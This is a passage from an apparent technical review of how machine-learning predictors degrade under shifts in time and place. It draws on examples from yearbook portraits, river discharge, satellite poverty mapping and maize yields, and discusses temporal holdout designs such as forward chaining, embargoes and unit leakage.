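The last column checks whether the later years were simply harder. Adding training data from those years restored most of the lost score on five tasks, which suggests shift rather than harder examples. On hospital readmission it lowered the score further, so outdated training data may explain little of the nearly 12-point fall there. The check also probably overstates how much the added data helps, because the predictors trained on all years may have seen many of the test examples. According to the appendix, the later-year test sets contain every example from those years, including those set aside for training.

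Accuracy on the portraits did not decline steadily with the number of years since the training period. It was higher for 1991–1996 than for 1981–1986. The benchmark also compared 13 training methods, several of them designed to resist distribution shift, and none was consistently more robust than ordinary training on the pooled data.

### Does the choice of model matter?

*Drift Happens* (2026) tests whether some kinds of neural network decay more slowly than others. It uses the yearbook portraits, 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and research preprints from 2000 to 2025. For every year, or half-year for the reviews, each network was trained on all the data up to that point and tested on every period, earlier and later. There were 21 image models and about as many for each text task, and scores are averaged over three to five training runs.

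The paper defines decay as the mean score on held-out data from a predictor's last training period (the diagonal of the matrix) minus the mean score across all cells for later periods. Its main finding is that the models that fit their own period best lose the most afterwards. Among the image models, convolutional networks, which build up features from small patches, were the most accurate and lost up to 13.9 points. A small multilayer perceptron, whose design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours, lost 7.1. Pretrained image encoders, unchanged except for a new final layer, lost 7.9 to 10.4. According to the paper, precise local features, such as details around the eyes, separate the classes well within a period but are the first to go out of date.

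The two classes are about equally common, so guessing gets 50% right, and a model that starts near 50% can lose little accuracy before it is no better than guessing. To account for this, the last column below gives the decay as a fraction of the model's original margin over guessing.

| Image model | Own period (%) | Later years (%) | Decay (points) | Share of margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-L (convolutional) | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 32% |
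| ConvNeXt-S (pretrained) | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 | 31% |
| MLP-S (perceptron) | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 | 37% |
| DINOv3-S (pretrained) | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50% |

By this measure, the perceptron decayed faster than the large convolutional network. The convolutional network also had the highest average accuracy on later years of all 21 models, so a user would do better with it even though its decay was larger. However, the paper reports that the curves converge and cross at the longest lags, where the accuracy of all models approaches chance.

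The averages also hide large differences between cutoffs. For models trained up to 1944, the pretrained encoders lost 21.4 points on average and the convolutional networks 16.7, the reverse of the overall ranking. Most models trained up to 1978 did better on later portraits than on those of 1978, the convolutional networks by 5.3 points. Ageing cannot have improved them, so the late 1970s were probably a hard period for this task, which would also fit the uneven results in *Wild-Time*. A decay score that compares different test years therefore also reflects how difficult each year is.

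On the Amazon reviews, models predicted the star rating and were scored by squared error, averaged equally over the five ratings. Recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, had some of the lowest errors at first, but their error then grew by 0.106 to 0.128. Networks that ignored word order started with a higher error, about 0.76, which grew by 0.075 to 0.089. DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language encoder, was the steadiest, with a rise of 0.043. On the preprints, most models lost around 3 points, but DeBERTa-v3 lost 6.5, the second-largest loss. A model that decays slowly on one task may therefore decay quickly on another.

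### Can a predictor be updated for a future nobody has seen?

If data change in a regular way, we might be able to work out the next predictor from the previous ones. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tested this idea on news articles and four of the *Wild-Time* datasets. They trained a model on each period in turn, starting from the previous model's parameters. This gave a sequence of parameters θ_1, …, θ_t. They then tried to construct better parameters for later periods without any later data.

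One method averages the past parameters. Another shrinks the latest ones slightly towards zero, to make the model less confident. The most ambitious continues the recent trend:

θ_future = θ_t + α · (θ_t − θ_{t−Δt}) / Δt,

where Δt is the time between the two latest models and α sets how far to go. To choose α honestly, the researchers went back one period, looked for the value that would have worked best for the present, and used that value for the future.

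No method consistently beat the most recent model. On preprint titles, the latest model was right 47.3% of the time over the following years, compared with 41.1% for averaging and 40.7% for extrapolation. On satellite images, extrapolation reduced accuracy from 32.3% to 12.5%. Shrinking helped somewhat on the news tasks and made almost no difference on the other four. When the researchers chose α using future data on one of the news tasks, the best value was often below one and sometimes negative, which means the better direction was sometimes backwards.

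Extrapolating a neural network's parameters over time is difficult partly because very different parameters can compute the same function, so the path from θ_1 to θ_t need not track the change in the data. In an artificial example, Madaan and colleagues let the true coefficients of a linear relationship follow a cubic curve over time. Linear regression recovered the coefficients, and extrapolating them worked well, but extrapolating the parameters of a neural network fitted to the same data worked much less well.

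Their more general argument applies to any method, including linear regression. Past data are compatible with many futures, and a method that does well in one of them will do badly in another. Suppose the advantage of new maize hybrids grew by 0.1 tonnes a year from 2015 to 2019. By 2025 it may have grown by another 0.6 tonnes because breeders kept improving the seed, or not at all because every farmer was already using the best hybrid. The records up to 2019 are identical in both cases. Extrapolating the trend gives the right prediction in the first case but one that is 0.6 tonnes too high in the second. Keeping the 2019 predictor gives a prediction that is 0.6 tonnes too low in the first case and right in the second. To choose between the two methods, the ministry has to assume something about how yields change.

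The experiments alone would not establish this, because they covered only simple forms of extrapolation and several of the datasets had little more than a dozen yearly snapshots. A better method or finer data might improve the results. But a better method would still rest on an assumption about change, and Madaan and colleagues ask researchers to state theirs. Some assumptions are safe, such as that winter will return. Schirmer and colleagues use a weaker one, a bound on gradual change. It implies that the latest predictor will not become much worse in the next period, but not how to adjust that predictor. For the hybrids, the ministry could look at seed sales since 2019 to help tell the two futures apart before any new yields came in.

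## How a change of place degrades a predictor

When the ministry forecasts another year in its own 200 counties, it can start from last year's harvest. Each new year has one immediate predecessor, which is usually in the training data. A county across the border has several neighbours at different distances, and the nearest may be the least like it. Schirmer and colleagues could assume that one period differs only slightly from the next, but no such bound holds in general between neighbouring places. A mountain ridge can separate a wet county from a dry one, and farmers on either side of a national border may pay very different prices for fertiliser.

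Predicting for a new place is easier than predicting for a new year in one respect, because training counties can surround a new county on all sides, whereas nobody forecasting 2025 has records from 2026. But the places without records often make up whole regions. *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (Funato and Sawada, 2025) reports that most river gauges with data from 2016 to 2024 are in North America, Europe and Australia, while vast areas of Asia, Africa and South America have few. *Challenges in data-based geospatial modeling for environmental research and practice* (Koldasbayeva, Tregubova and colleagues, 2023) lists the cost of collecting data as one cause of such gaps. If poorer regions keep fewer records, a predictor's new places will differ from its training places in wealth as well as location.

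### What differs between places

The new place may have inputs that never occurred in training. Suppose the average July temperature lies between 18 and 26 °C in the 200 counties but is 31 °C in a valley across the border. A decision tree predicts the mean yield of the training records in the same branch, so its prediction for the valley is the mean yield of the hottest home counties. A linear model extends its slope beyond the training range. If warmth helped maize in the cool home counties, the model will predict a higher yield in the valley than in any home county, even though the heat there kills the crop. The training records cannot show how wrong either prediction is, because none of them comes from such a hot place.

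Unmeasured local causes can make the same input lead to different outcomes in different places. Willard, Ciulla and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Learning Approaches for Predictions in Unmonitored Basins*, predicted daily water temperature in American streams without using any measurements from the test sites. Errors were larger where deep groundwater or dams affected the stream than where air temperature controlled it. For example, two streams can have the same hot weather, but one stays cool because groundwater feeds it. The main models had this problem even with 274 attributes of each catchment as inputs, so these attributes probably describe such influences only in part.

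Differences in customs and prices can also degrade a predictor in a new place. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing predictors under distribution shift, gives the example of roofs in satellite images. In Kenya and Uganda, a metal roof suggests a wealthier household than a thatched one, but in other countries metal roofs may belong to poorer households.

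Sometimes two places differ only in how the outcome is measured. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (2026), by Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, uses a wealth index built from household surveys in 34 African countries. To make the surveys comparable, the researchers recoded the materials of floors, walls and roofs into three grades (natural, rudimentary and finished), and did much the same for toilets and water sources. They also dropped any possession with more than 10% of answers missing. Without such steps, two equally wealthy villages in different countries could get different index values because their questionnaires differed. A predictor trained in one country would then look wrong in the other, even if the link between images and actual wealth was the same in both.

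A predictor may also rely on clues to a record's location instead of what causes the outcome. If the north of one country is poor, a predictor with latitude among its inputs can learn to associate north with poverty, which may be false in a neighbouring country. Pettersson and Daoud (2025), in *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping*, warn that models using latitude and longitude fail to generalise to unseen countries. Images can also reveal location, for instance through soil colour. Such clues improve the score on random test data from the same places. Koldasbayeva and colleagues mention a forest-biomass map that looked accurate until researchers validated it spatially.

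### A worked example: the missing soil variable

Suppose the country across the border has no soil map, so the ministry drops soil type and predicts yield from summer rainfall alone. In reality the crop uses both the rain R and the water W stored in the soil, and it yields

Y = 0.02 · (R + W),

with R and W in millimetres and Y in tonnes per hectare. Loam stores 150 mm and sand stores 50 mm. Of the 200 home counties, 160 have loam and 40 have sand, in the same proportion at every level of rainfall. Under squared error, the best prediction from rainfall alone is the mean yield at that rainfall, f(R) = 0.02 · R + 2.6.

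| Summer rain (mm) | Yield on loam | Yield on sand | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 250 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 300 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| 350 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 9.6 |

The predicted yield is 0.4 tonnes too low on loam and 1.6 tonnes too high on sand, which gives an RMSE of 0.8 in the home region. Across the border, rainfall has the same distribution, but nine counties in ten have sandy soil. The RMSE there is 1.5, and the average prediction is 1.4 tonnes too high. A predictor fitted to rainfall and yields from that region would have an RMSE of only 0.6, so the region is not harder to predict.

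Writing Z for the soil, the relationship that the predictor needs in place s is

P(Y | R, s) = Σ_z P(Y | R, Z = z) · P(Z = z | R, s).

The first factor, how maize grows on a given soil, is the same in both countries, but the second, the mix of soils at a given rainfall, differs. For a predictor that uses only rainfall, this difference is a relationship shift, and no comparison of the two countries' rainfall will reveal it. If the predictor also used soil type, the difference would be an input shift.

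Adding soil type would solve the problem here, because the predictor could learn from the 40 sandy counties how sand affects yields. If all 200 home counties had loam, the soil column would contain a single value and the predictor could learn nothing from it.

In its own counties, the ministry could forecast 2025 yields fairly well without a soil map. A sandy county's past yields are low for its rainfall, so a predictor that uses them can correct for the soil without soil data. In Yuval and Rosset's model, the soil's effect is the lasting county effect u_s, which is unknown for a new county. Omitting a variable that hardly changes over time can therefore have little effect on forecasts for the same counties but cause large errors in a new place.

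### Poverty maps for countries without surveys

Household surveys are expensive, and *WILDS* (Koh et al.) reports that seven African countries had either never held a national survey of consumption or assets or had gone more than a decade between surveys. Researchers therefore train predictors of wealth on satellite images of surveyed villages and apply them elsewhere. The paper's PovertyMap-WILDS dataset tests this approach. It covers 19,669 villages and urban neighbourhoods in 23 African countries, surveyed between 2009 and 2016. The input is an image about 7 km across, with seven Landsat channels and one for night-time lights. The outcome is an index of household assets.

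In each of five splits, Koh and colleagues trained a neural network on about 10,000 images from 13 or 14 countries. They tested it on other villages in those countries and on villages in four or five countries absent from the training data. They measured the Pearson correlation r between predicted and actual wealth. They also calculated r separately for urban and rural places and reported the lower of the two.

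Later studies made similar comparisons. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) retrained the standard network on one of the five splits and tested it on ten unseen countries. Zheng and colleagues used a much larger network, pretrained on three million pairs of unlabelled satellite images. The review *Poverty Mapping* (2026) lists two more studies, one of which used Twitter data along with images.

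| Study | Measure | Countries seen in training | Unseen countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, all places | r | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Koh and colleagues, lower of urban and rural | r | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* | r | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Zheng and colleagues | r² | 0.68 | above 0.65 |
| Study with Twitter data, in *Poverty Mapping* | R² | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Malawi, Tanzania and Uganda, in *Poverty Mapping* | R² | 0.72–0.78 | 0.40–0.54 |

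In the 2020 results, the overall correlation fell by only 0.04, but the lower of the urban and rural correlations fell by 0.12. Much of the overall correlation comes from distinguishing towns from villages, which the network could evidently still do in a new country. It was worse at distinguishing poor villages from less poor ones, which a rural aid programme would need to do.

The network scored lower on the unseen countries partly because it had not been trained on them. When Koh and colleagues trained it on the same number of images drawn from all the countries, its score rose from 0.78 to 0.83 on the test countries and from 0.46 to 0.60 on their rural villages. Some of this improvement may come from near-copies of test images in the training set, since neighbouring villages can have overlapping images.

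In *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, Crasto and Rolf (2025) raised the scores on unseen countries to 0.82 overall and 0.57 for the lower of the two groups, matching the original network's scores inside its training countries. A gap may remain, because the new method may also do better inside those countries. The method takes each image's coordinates as input, so the warning from Pettersson and Daoud is too general. The best version passes the coordinates through a network pretrained on geotagged photographs, which may have given it some information about the unseen countries. But even a simple sine and cosine encoding of the coordinates did not reduce performance, with scores of 0.78 and 0.48.

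Errors in the overall level do not affect correlation. If the whole region across the border in the maize example had sandy soil, the predictions would correlate perfectly with the yields but would all be 1.6 tonnes too high. Such an error lowers R² but not r². Zheng and colleagues conclude that the ranking of places carries over to new countries better than the absolute level of wealth. A ranking is enough to find the poorest tenth of villages in one country, but not to decide which villages fall below a fixed poverty line.

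That decision is difficult even where surveys exist. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) reached an R² of 0.75 on neighbourhoods across 38 African countries. They kept the test neighbourhoods spatially separate from the training ones, but did not hold out whole countries for this score. The median 90% prediction interval was 28.7 points wide on a wealth scale from 0 to 100. When they used the predictions to classify neighbourhoods by a poverty line of 20 points, they misclassified a fifth of the neighbourhoods below the line as above it. Pettersson and Daoud held out whole surveys, and their better models reached an R² of only 0.55 to 0.57. Differences in models and data could explain much of that gap, and some of the held-out surveys came from countries that also had other surveys in training.

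The scores for Malawi, Tanzania and Uganda may be low partly because the study covered only three countries. A predictor tested on one country could train on at most two others, so it had little chance to learn which signs of wealth hold across borders.

### Near on the ground or near in the inputs

Geographic distance is the number of kilometres between two places. Distance in input space measures how much their inputs differ. A common version is

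d(x, x′) = √( Σ_k ((x_k − x′_k) / σ_k)² ),

where x_k and x′_k are the values of input k in the two places and σ_k is that input's standard deviation in the training data. Dividing by σ_k stops an input from dominating merely because its units are small.

The two distances often agree, because nearby places tend to share their weather and terrain. In PovertyMap-WILDS, villages closer together also had more similar wealth. But a valley and a ridge 5 km above it can have very different temperatures, and two plains on different continents may have almost the same climate. On Zheng and colleagues' maps, about 80% of Africa's wealth inequality is within countries, so a poor village may have more in common with a poor village abroad than with its own capital.

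Another dataset in *WILDS*, which uses satellite images to identify land use, may include places that are far apart but similar. The training images were all from before 2013, and Africa and Oceania supplied the fewest. On images from 2016 onwards, the classifier was right 59% of the time in Oceania, its best region, and 32% in Africa. Koh and colleagues suggest that buildings in Oceania look more like those in regions with plenty of data than buildings in Africa do. The passage of time also contributed to the gap, because the classifier was right about 70% of the time in both regions on test images from the training years.

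Distance in input space covers only the measured inputs. In the soil example, a sandy county and a loamy one with equal rainfall have an input distance of zero because soil type is not a measured input. Geographic distance could be the better guide there if the sandy counties across the border adjoin sandy counties at home.

Funato and Sawada compared the two kinds of distance on 87 river basins in Japan. Their method runs 43 simple hydrological models, averages the results with weights fitted to each basin, and corrects the average with a small neural network. Weights can't be fitted to a basin without a gauge, so one version of the method copies them from the nearest gauged basin, and another estimates them by regression from basin attributes such as rainfall, snowfall, soil and land use. They also included an LSTM, a neural network for time series, trained on all the gauged basins together.

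Each score below is the median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is the R² of the predicted daily flow, over the same 17 test basins. For each row, the researchers drew 100 random sets of training basins.

| Training basins | Weights from the nearest basin | Weights from basin attributes | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.17 | −0.61 | −0.28 |
| 10 | −0.07 | 0.37 | −0.14 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.48 | −0.61 |
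| 50 | 0.14 | 0.55 | −0.17 |
| 70 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

With ten or more training basins, the regression on basin attributes worked much better than copying the geographically nearest basin. With only three, the regression had too little to learn from, and copying was less bad. The two methods differ in more than their measure of distance, because the regression combines information from all the training basins while copying uses only one. Some earlier studies had found the nearest basin to be a good donor.

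The small number of training basins makes the LSTM's poor scores less surprising. Eight years of training data give about 2,900 daily records per basin, but 20 basins provide only 20 examples of how soil and terrain affect a river. More years from the same gauges would not provide more examples.

### Training on a single region

Funato and Sawada then tested the effect of training only on basins that lie close together. They divided the 70 basins outside the test set into five regions, trained on one region at a time, and predicted flow in the same 17 test basins. For comparison, they trained on 15 basins scattered at random. Both arrangements used training data from 1993–2000 and test data from 2001–2006, so the period changed as well as the place, but the change of period doesn't explain a difference between the two arrangements.

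For most regions, training on a single region was only slightly worse than training on scattered basins. The main exceptions were Hokkaido and Tohoku in the north, where heavy snow does not reach the rivers until it melts. When the nearest-basin version had only basins from these regions to copy from, its accuracy fell markedly. Training on western Japan, which has less snow, caused no similar drop. The regression on attributes was more consistent across regions, and the LSTM was less accurate overall and more erratic.

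This suggests that concentrating the training basins in one region does limited harm if their conditions resemble those of the test basins. Snow was the likely reason for the failures, but the experiment did not vary snow and distance independently. The experiment may also understate the effect of distance. The researchers chose the 17 test basins to represent different parts of Japan, so some of them were probably near any given training region. All the basins are also in Japan, where climate and geology differ less than they do between continents.

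American data also suggest that training on diverse places helps. Willard and colleagues used 1,362 stream sites to compare a model trained on sites from the whole country with models trained on a single region, models trained on sites with similar attributes, and models transferred from individual sites. The national model was the most accurate, but it also had the most training data, so diversity may not be the whole explanation. They also cite work by Fang and colleagues on river flow and soil moisture, in which a diverse training set gave better predictions than a more similar one of equal size. Fang and colleagues tested on basins that were already in the training set, so their result may not carry over fully to new places.

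If the ministry can afford yield surveys in 15 counties across the border, it should therefore not simply choose the 15 nearest, because data from counties that differ in rainfall, temperature and soil would make the predictor more accurate in the rest of the country. Since the ministry has no soil map there, the surveyors should also record the soil.

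## Holding out the future: temporal splits

The ministry wants to know how well it will forecast 2025 in its own 200 counties, so it has to treat some recorded years as if they had not happened yet. It can build this temporal holdout in several ways, which estimate different things.

### A single cut

The simplest temporal holdout splits the data at a single date. The ministry trains on 2000–2015 and tests on 2016–2019. It must use only data from before the cut to compute anything it needs, such as the means and standard deviations for rescaling the inputs. *MarathonTS* (2026), a benchmark for synthetic time series, applies this rule even to the thresholds that define its prediction tasks.

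Settings should also be tuned only on data from before the cut. If the ministry tries 100 settings and reports whichever did best on 2016–2019, part of that score is luck. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (Li, 2026) puts the inflation at up to about ς√(2 ln N), where N is the number of settings and ς is the standard error of each one's score. With 100 settings, the inflation can reach about three standard errors. The ministry can avoid this by training on 2000–2012, choosing its settings on 2013–2015, and scoring the chosen model on 2016–2019 only once.

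A single cut estimates the error of one predictor over one stretch of years, which is part of one row in the matrix of training and test periods. This estimate suits a ministry that fits a predictor once and then uses it for four years. It is less reliable for predicting error in 2025, because the predictor in use would have four more years of training data and because 2016–2019 may have been unusual. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) adds that, with a single series, one cut gives only one forecast at each distance into the future.

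### Forward chaining

Forward chaining, also called walk-forward or rolling-origin evaluation, repeats the test, each time moving the cut between training and test data to a later date. The training window can expand to include each new year, or slide, dropping the oldest year whenever it adds a new one.

| Design | Training years | Test years | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut | 2000–2015 | 2016–2019 | Error of one ageing predictor over the four years after training |
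| Expanding window | 2000–2009, then 2000–2010, up to 2000–2018 | 2010, then 2011, up to 2019 | Average error one year ahead if the ministry retrains every year on all its records |
| Sliding window | 2000–2009, then 2001–2010, up to 2009–2018 | 2010, then 2011, up to 2019 | The same if it retrains on the latest ten years only |

Forward chaining evaluates a retraining routine. Here it tests ten different predictors, none of which will forecast 2025. If the ministry doesn't intend to retrain every year, it should not do so in the test either. *Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting library, likewise recommends the window that best matches actual use. An expanding window uses all the earlier data, which helps when the record is short. A sliding window drops data on old hybrids sooner and keeps the amount of training data constant.

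The early predictors in an expanding window have little to learn from, and Li proves that no design that trains only on the past can escape this. Suppose the record has T periods and the earliest test period is number p. The predictor tested on p can train on at most p − 1 periods, and there can be at most T − p + 1 test periods. Adding these and dividing by T gives

α + β ≤ 1,

where α is the smallest share of the record that any of the predictors trains on and β is the share that serves as test data. The ministry's design has α = β = 0.5. If it also wanted to test on 2005, one of its predictors would have to make do with five years of data.

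On average, the ten predictors in the expanding design have 14.5 years of training data, whereas the one that forecasts 2025 will have 20. If more data help, the average score therefore somewhat understates how well the final predictor will perform. It also favours simple predictors, which need less data, over complex ones that might overtake them with the full record. Li suggests reporting each fold's error against its training size, so that readers can see how error changes as the training data grow.

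*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) separates the effect of time order from that of small training sets by running forward chaining, then shuffling the rows and repeating the test with folds of the same sizes. Any difference between the two results must come from the order. The difference was close to zero, as expected, on datasets whose supposed time column was really a duration, such as hours worked per week. A large difference still combines two effects, because shuffling puts near-copies of test rows back into the training set and also removes any shift.

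Like any split of past records, forward chaining cannot detect a break that occurs after the last record. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* warns that forward chaining will then grossly underestimate the error. Pretraining may also have included data from the test years, wherever the analyst splits the records.

### The embargo

An embargo is an interval between the training and test data that the analyst discards. One reason to use one is that outcomes arrive late. Suppose official yields come out 14 months after the harvest. A ministry forecasting yields in July 2025 will not yet know those of 2024, so a fair test on 2019 must stop training at 2017 and discard 2018.

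Late outcomes are easy to overlook when each record carries the date of the forecast instead of the date of the outcome. *4Cast Lab* (2026) describes a forecasting application and explains that, for forecasts h periods ahead, the outcomes of the last h − 1 training rows are still unknown at the time of the first test forecast. The application does not remove these rows automatically, so the user has to. *MarathonTS* leaves a gap of 168 hours between neighbouring parts of each hourly series, which matches both its longest forecast horizon and its longest lagged input. The two gaps take up 336 hours out of 10,000.

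The other reason is autocorrelation. Li demonstrates its effect on pure noise, using 3,000 independent random values as simulated share-price returns. The task was to predict the sum of the next 20 returns from smoothed averages of past ones, so no real skill was possible. The predictor copied the outcome of the training record with the most similar inputs, much as the crude predictor did for East and West. Two outcomes d steps apart share 20 − d of their 20 returns, so their correlation is (20 − d)/20.

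The false correlation between predictions and outcomes came from how close the training records were to the test records, not from how many came after them. With five random folds, the correlation was 0.32. With five unbroken blocks, it was 0.004, although both designs trained on 80% of the series, including data from after the test records. When Li removed all training records within a given distance of each test record, the false correlation fell from 0.34 with nothing removed to 0.13 at two steps and 0.04 at six, and it was gone by about 14.

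Li recommends a gap equal to the outcome's horizon plus two or three times the period over which autocorrelation fades. This makes sense when there are training data on both sides of the test block, but it can be too long for forward chaining. If the ministry will have last year's yields when it makes a forecast, it can use their resemblance to this year's, and discarding them would make the test harder than the actual task. The gap then needs to cover only the delay before outcomes are known.

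An embargo does not deal with shift either. If the ministry tests on 2015, the year a new hybrid arrived, and drops only 2014 and 2016 from training, the predictor still trains on 2017–2019, when the hybrid was already in use. In Li's terms, such a test shows whether a model could have fitted that era, but not whether it could have forecast it.

### Horizon, seasons and the number of test years

A predictor's horizon, or how far ahead it forecasts, can matter more than the choice of window. According to *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, the latest values may dominate a forecast one step ahead but be irrelevant 400 steps ahead, where trend and season matter most. *Greykite* therefore recommends test periods as long as the horizon in use.

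AIFL (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) is a neural network that uses weather forecasts to predict daily river flow around the world up to ten days ahead. Its median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency was 0.53 when the inputs were all one-day weather forecasts. When the same network was given longer-range weather forecasts, the median fell steadily and was negative beyond five days. The 0.53 is therefore the wrong figure to use when deciding about an evacuation a week ahead.

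Test periods should also contain whole seasons. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), on retail sales, tests on one complete year so that fluctuations within the year do not affect the results. AIFL's test period runs from January 2021 to September 2024, so it includes October to December three times and every other month four times. This imbalance is small, but a test running only from January to September would have missed the autumn floods.

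Even a complete year is only one draw of a year. All 200 counties share its weather, so their errors tend to be large or small together. Let the loss in county s and year t be

L(s, t) = μ + a_t + e(s, t),

where μ is the long-run average, a_t is common to all counties in year t, and e(s, t) is particular to the county and year. If these terms are independent, the average loss over n counties and m years has variance

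σ_a²/m + σ_e²/(mn).

Adding counties shrinks only the second term. With σ_a = 0.3 and σ_e = 1, one test year in 200 counties gives a standard error of 0.31, and ten times as many counties would reduce it only to 0.30. Five test years in the original 200 counties would reduce it to 0.14.

Test years are often scarce. *Climate-Driven Doubling of U.S. Maize Loss Probability* (2024) trained on 1999–2012, chose between models using 2014 and 2016, and tested on 2013 and 2015. The test therefore covers only two years, and the model was chosen using data from after 2013, one of those years. A separate trial left 2012, a severe drought year, out of the training data to see how the model performed under unfamiliar growing conditions, but its result describes only one drought.

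Slow cycles make the shortage worse. *Knowledge-guided machine learning for disentangling Pacific sea surface temperature variability across timescales* (2025) first held out 2015–2023, in which a pattern that repeats about every five years completes only one or two cycles. The researchers then repeated the analysis with nine cuts ranging from 1982 to 2015, each time testing on everything from the cut to the end of 2023, which brought in many more cycles. But the nine test sets overlap, so agreement between their scores is weaker evidence than agreement across nine separate periods would be.

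A method that does not learn from the training years can help identify a hard test year. If it and the learned models all do badly in the same year, that year was probably hard to forecast, but if only the learned models get worse, ageing is more likely. In *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway*, Chen, Uebbing and colleagues (2026) compared two learned weather models with a physics-based forecast at 12 stations over 2016–2022 and found no clear sign of ageing. Over all years, the RMSE for wind speed was 2.94 and 2.96 metres per second for the learned models and 2.89 for the physics-based forecast.

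### Keeping the places fixed

To isolate the effect of time, a test has to use the same places before and after the cut. Suppose the ministry's predictor misses by an average of 0.4 tonnes in 120 irrigated counties and 0.9 in 80 dry ones, year after year, for an overall average of 0.60. If 60 of the dry counties then stop reporting, the average over the remaining 140 is 0.47, and the predictor seems to have improved. The ministry can avoid this mistake by recalculating the earlier average on the same 140 counties.

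For AIFL, Taccari and colleagues had 18,588 river basins for training on 1980–2019, but only 2,003 still had continuous measurements in the test period. The number of active gauges drops sharply after 2015, mainly because many of the source datasets end in 2018 or 2019. The remaining basins are skewed towards large rivers. The mix of places therefore changed with the date, and comparing the average score on all the training basins with the average on the test basins would confuse the effect of place with the effect of time.

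Basin size affects the results. At 1,218 stations that AIFL shares with Google's global flood model, AIFL did better at 55% of the small catchments, while Google's model did better at 62% of the larger ones. Google's model was ahead overall, but AIFL might have been ahead on a test set with more small catchments.

Measuring the effect of time on AIFL would require scoring it on the same 2,003 basins in an earlier period that was also held out of training. Both periods would also need the same type of weather input, because the network was trained first on reconstructed past weather and then on weather forecasts. Even then, the comparison would cover only basins that kept their gauges. If gauges close more often in poor regions or on small streams, it cannot show how forecast accuracy has changed there.

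Taccari and colleagues considered holding out places as well as years, but decided that too few stations would remain for a representative test. Holding out only years is reasonable for forecasts at existing gauges.

### The same units on both sides of the cut

Splitting the ministry's records by date leaves every county in both the training and the held-out data. The same happens with patients, borrowers, machines and anything else that appears in the data repeatedly. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes the possible leakage as inadvertent recognition of the unit. For instance, if a hard drive has a distinctive pattern of wear, a predictor can learn to recognise that drive instead of the signs of failure.

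In *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, Hendel (2026) measured how recognisable such units are and how much this raises scores. The measure is the area under the curve (AUC). For yes-or-no outcomes, AUC is also called the c-statistic and is the probability that a positive case gets a higher score than a negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Hendel's two audits don't require a failure predictor. In the identity audit, a classifier predicts whether two records come from the same unit. In the timing audit, it predicts which of two records from one unit came first. For drives, the identity AUC was 1.00 even when the records were three to six months apart. The timing AUC was 0.53 for records less than a month apart and 0.73 for records three to six months apart. Hendel therefore advises making the gap between training and test data as long as the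 predictor will be in use, although drives remain just as recognisable after a longer gap.

Hendel then split the data at the 80th percentile of the dates and found that 95% of drives and 75% of mortgage loans had records on both sides. To measure the effect of this overlap, Hendel scored the same test rows after training on each of two sets. The first set contained no rows from the drives or loans being tested. In the second, earlier rows from those drives or loans replaced some of the other rows. Both sets had the same numbers of positive and negative rows, so neither easier test rows nor extra training data can explain a difference. The overlap raised AUC by 0.041 for drives and 0.043 for loans. When Hendel also discarded all rows between the 70th and 90th percentiles of the dates, the increase was 0.019 for drives, which could be chance, and 0.032 for loans.

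These increases overstate the predictor's performance if it is meant for new drives and new loans. They are also not a fair estimate of how much a drive's earlier data helps prediction, because the experiment labelled every row from a unit with an event as positive, however long before the event it came. A drive that is still running after the cut cannot have failed before it, so a positive label on its earlier rows reveals that it will fail later.

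A second experiment, which forecast sepsis within 12 hours in intensive care, removed this advantage. When random hours from the test patients went into training, AUC rose by 0.034 with raw measurements and by 0.151 with gaps filled by the last known value. When training could use only a patient's earlier hours, with outcomes already known by the cutoff, the increase disappeared (−0.004 and −0.007). However, all of those earlier hours were negative, so the model could learn little about sepsis from them. In other tasks, training on a unit's known past may help much more.

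The wrong split can also mislead researchers choosing between methods. When hours were split at random, so that the same patients appeared in the training and test sets, filling gaps with the last value seemed to improve AUC by 0.167 over raw measurements. The improvement was 0.050 when whole patients were held out.

Known units can stay in training if the predictor will be used on those same units and training includes only what was known at the time of prediction. The ministry meets both conditions because it will forecast the same 200 counties and will have their past yields. Leaving counties out of training would prevent the predictor from learning their lasting effects u_s and make its forecasts look worse than they will be. A data centre may likewise train on the past wear of its own drives, but not on labels that contain information about later failures.

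A hospital that admits new patients has no earlier records of them. Its test should use later patients and exclude any who also appear in training, because splitting only by date can leave the same patient in both sets, while splitting only by patient can train the model on records from after the test period. Many users have a mix of old and new cases. If a data centre replaces a fifth of its drives every year, it should report the scores for old and new drives separately, then weight them by how many of each it expects to have.

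### Do the scores hold in another period?

An analyst can check a split design by comparing its scores with scores from a period left out of the splits entirely. Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev (2025), in *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling*, did this for the field gentian, a flowering plant, in Norway and Sweden. They used records from 2003–2018 for training and cross-validation, and tested on the earlier years 1994–2002 because recent years had more sightings. The study therefore shows how well the scores carry over to an earlier period, but not to a later one.

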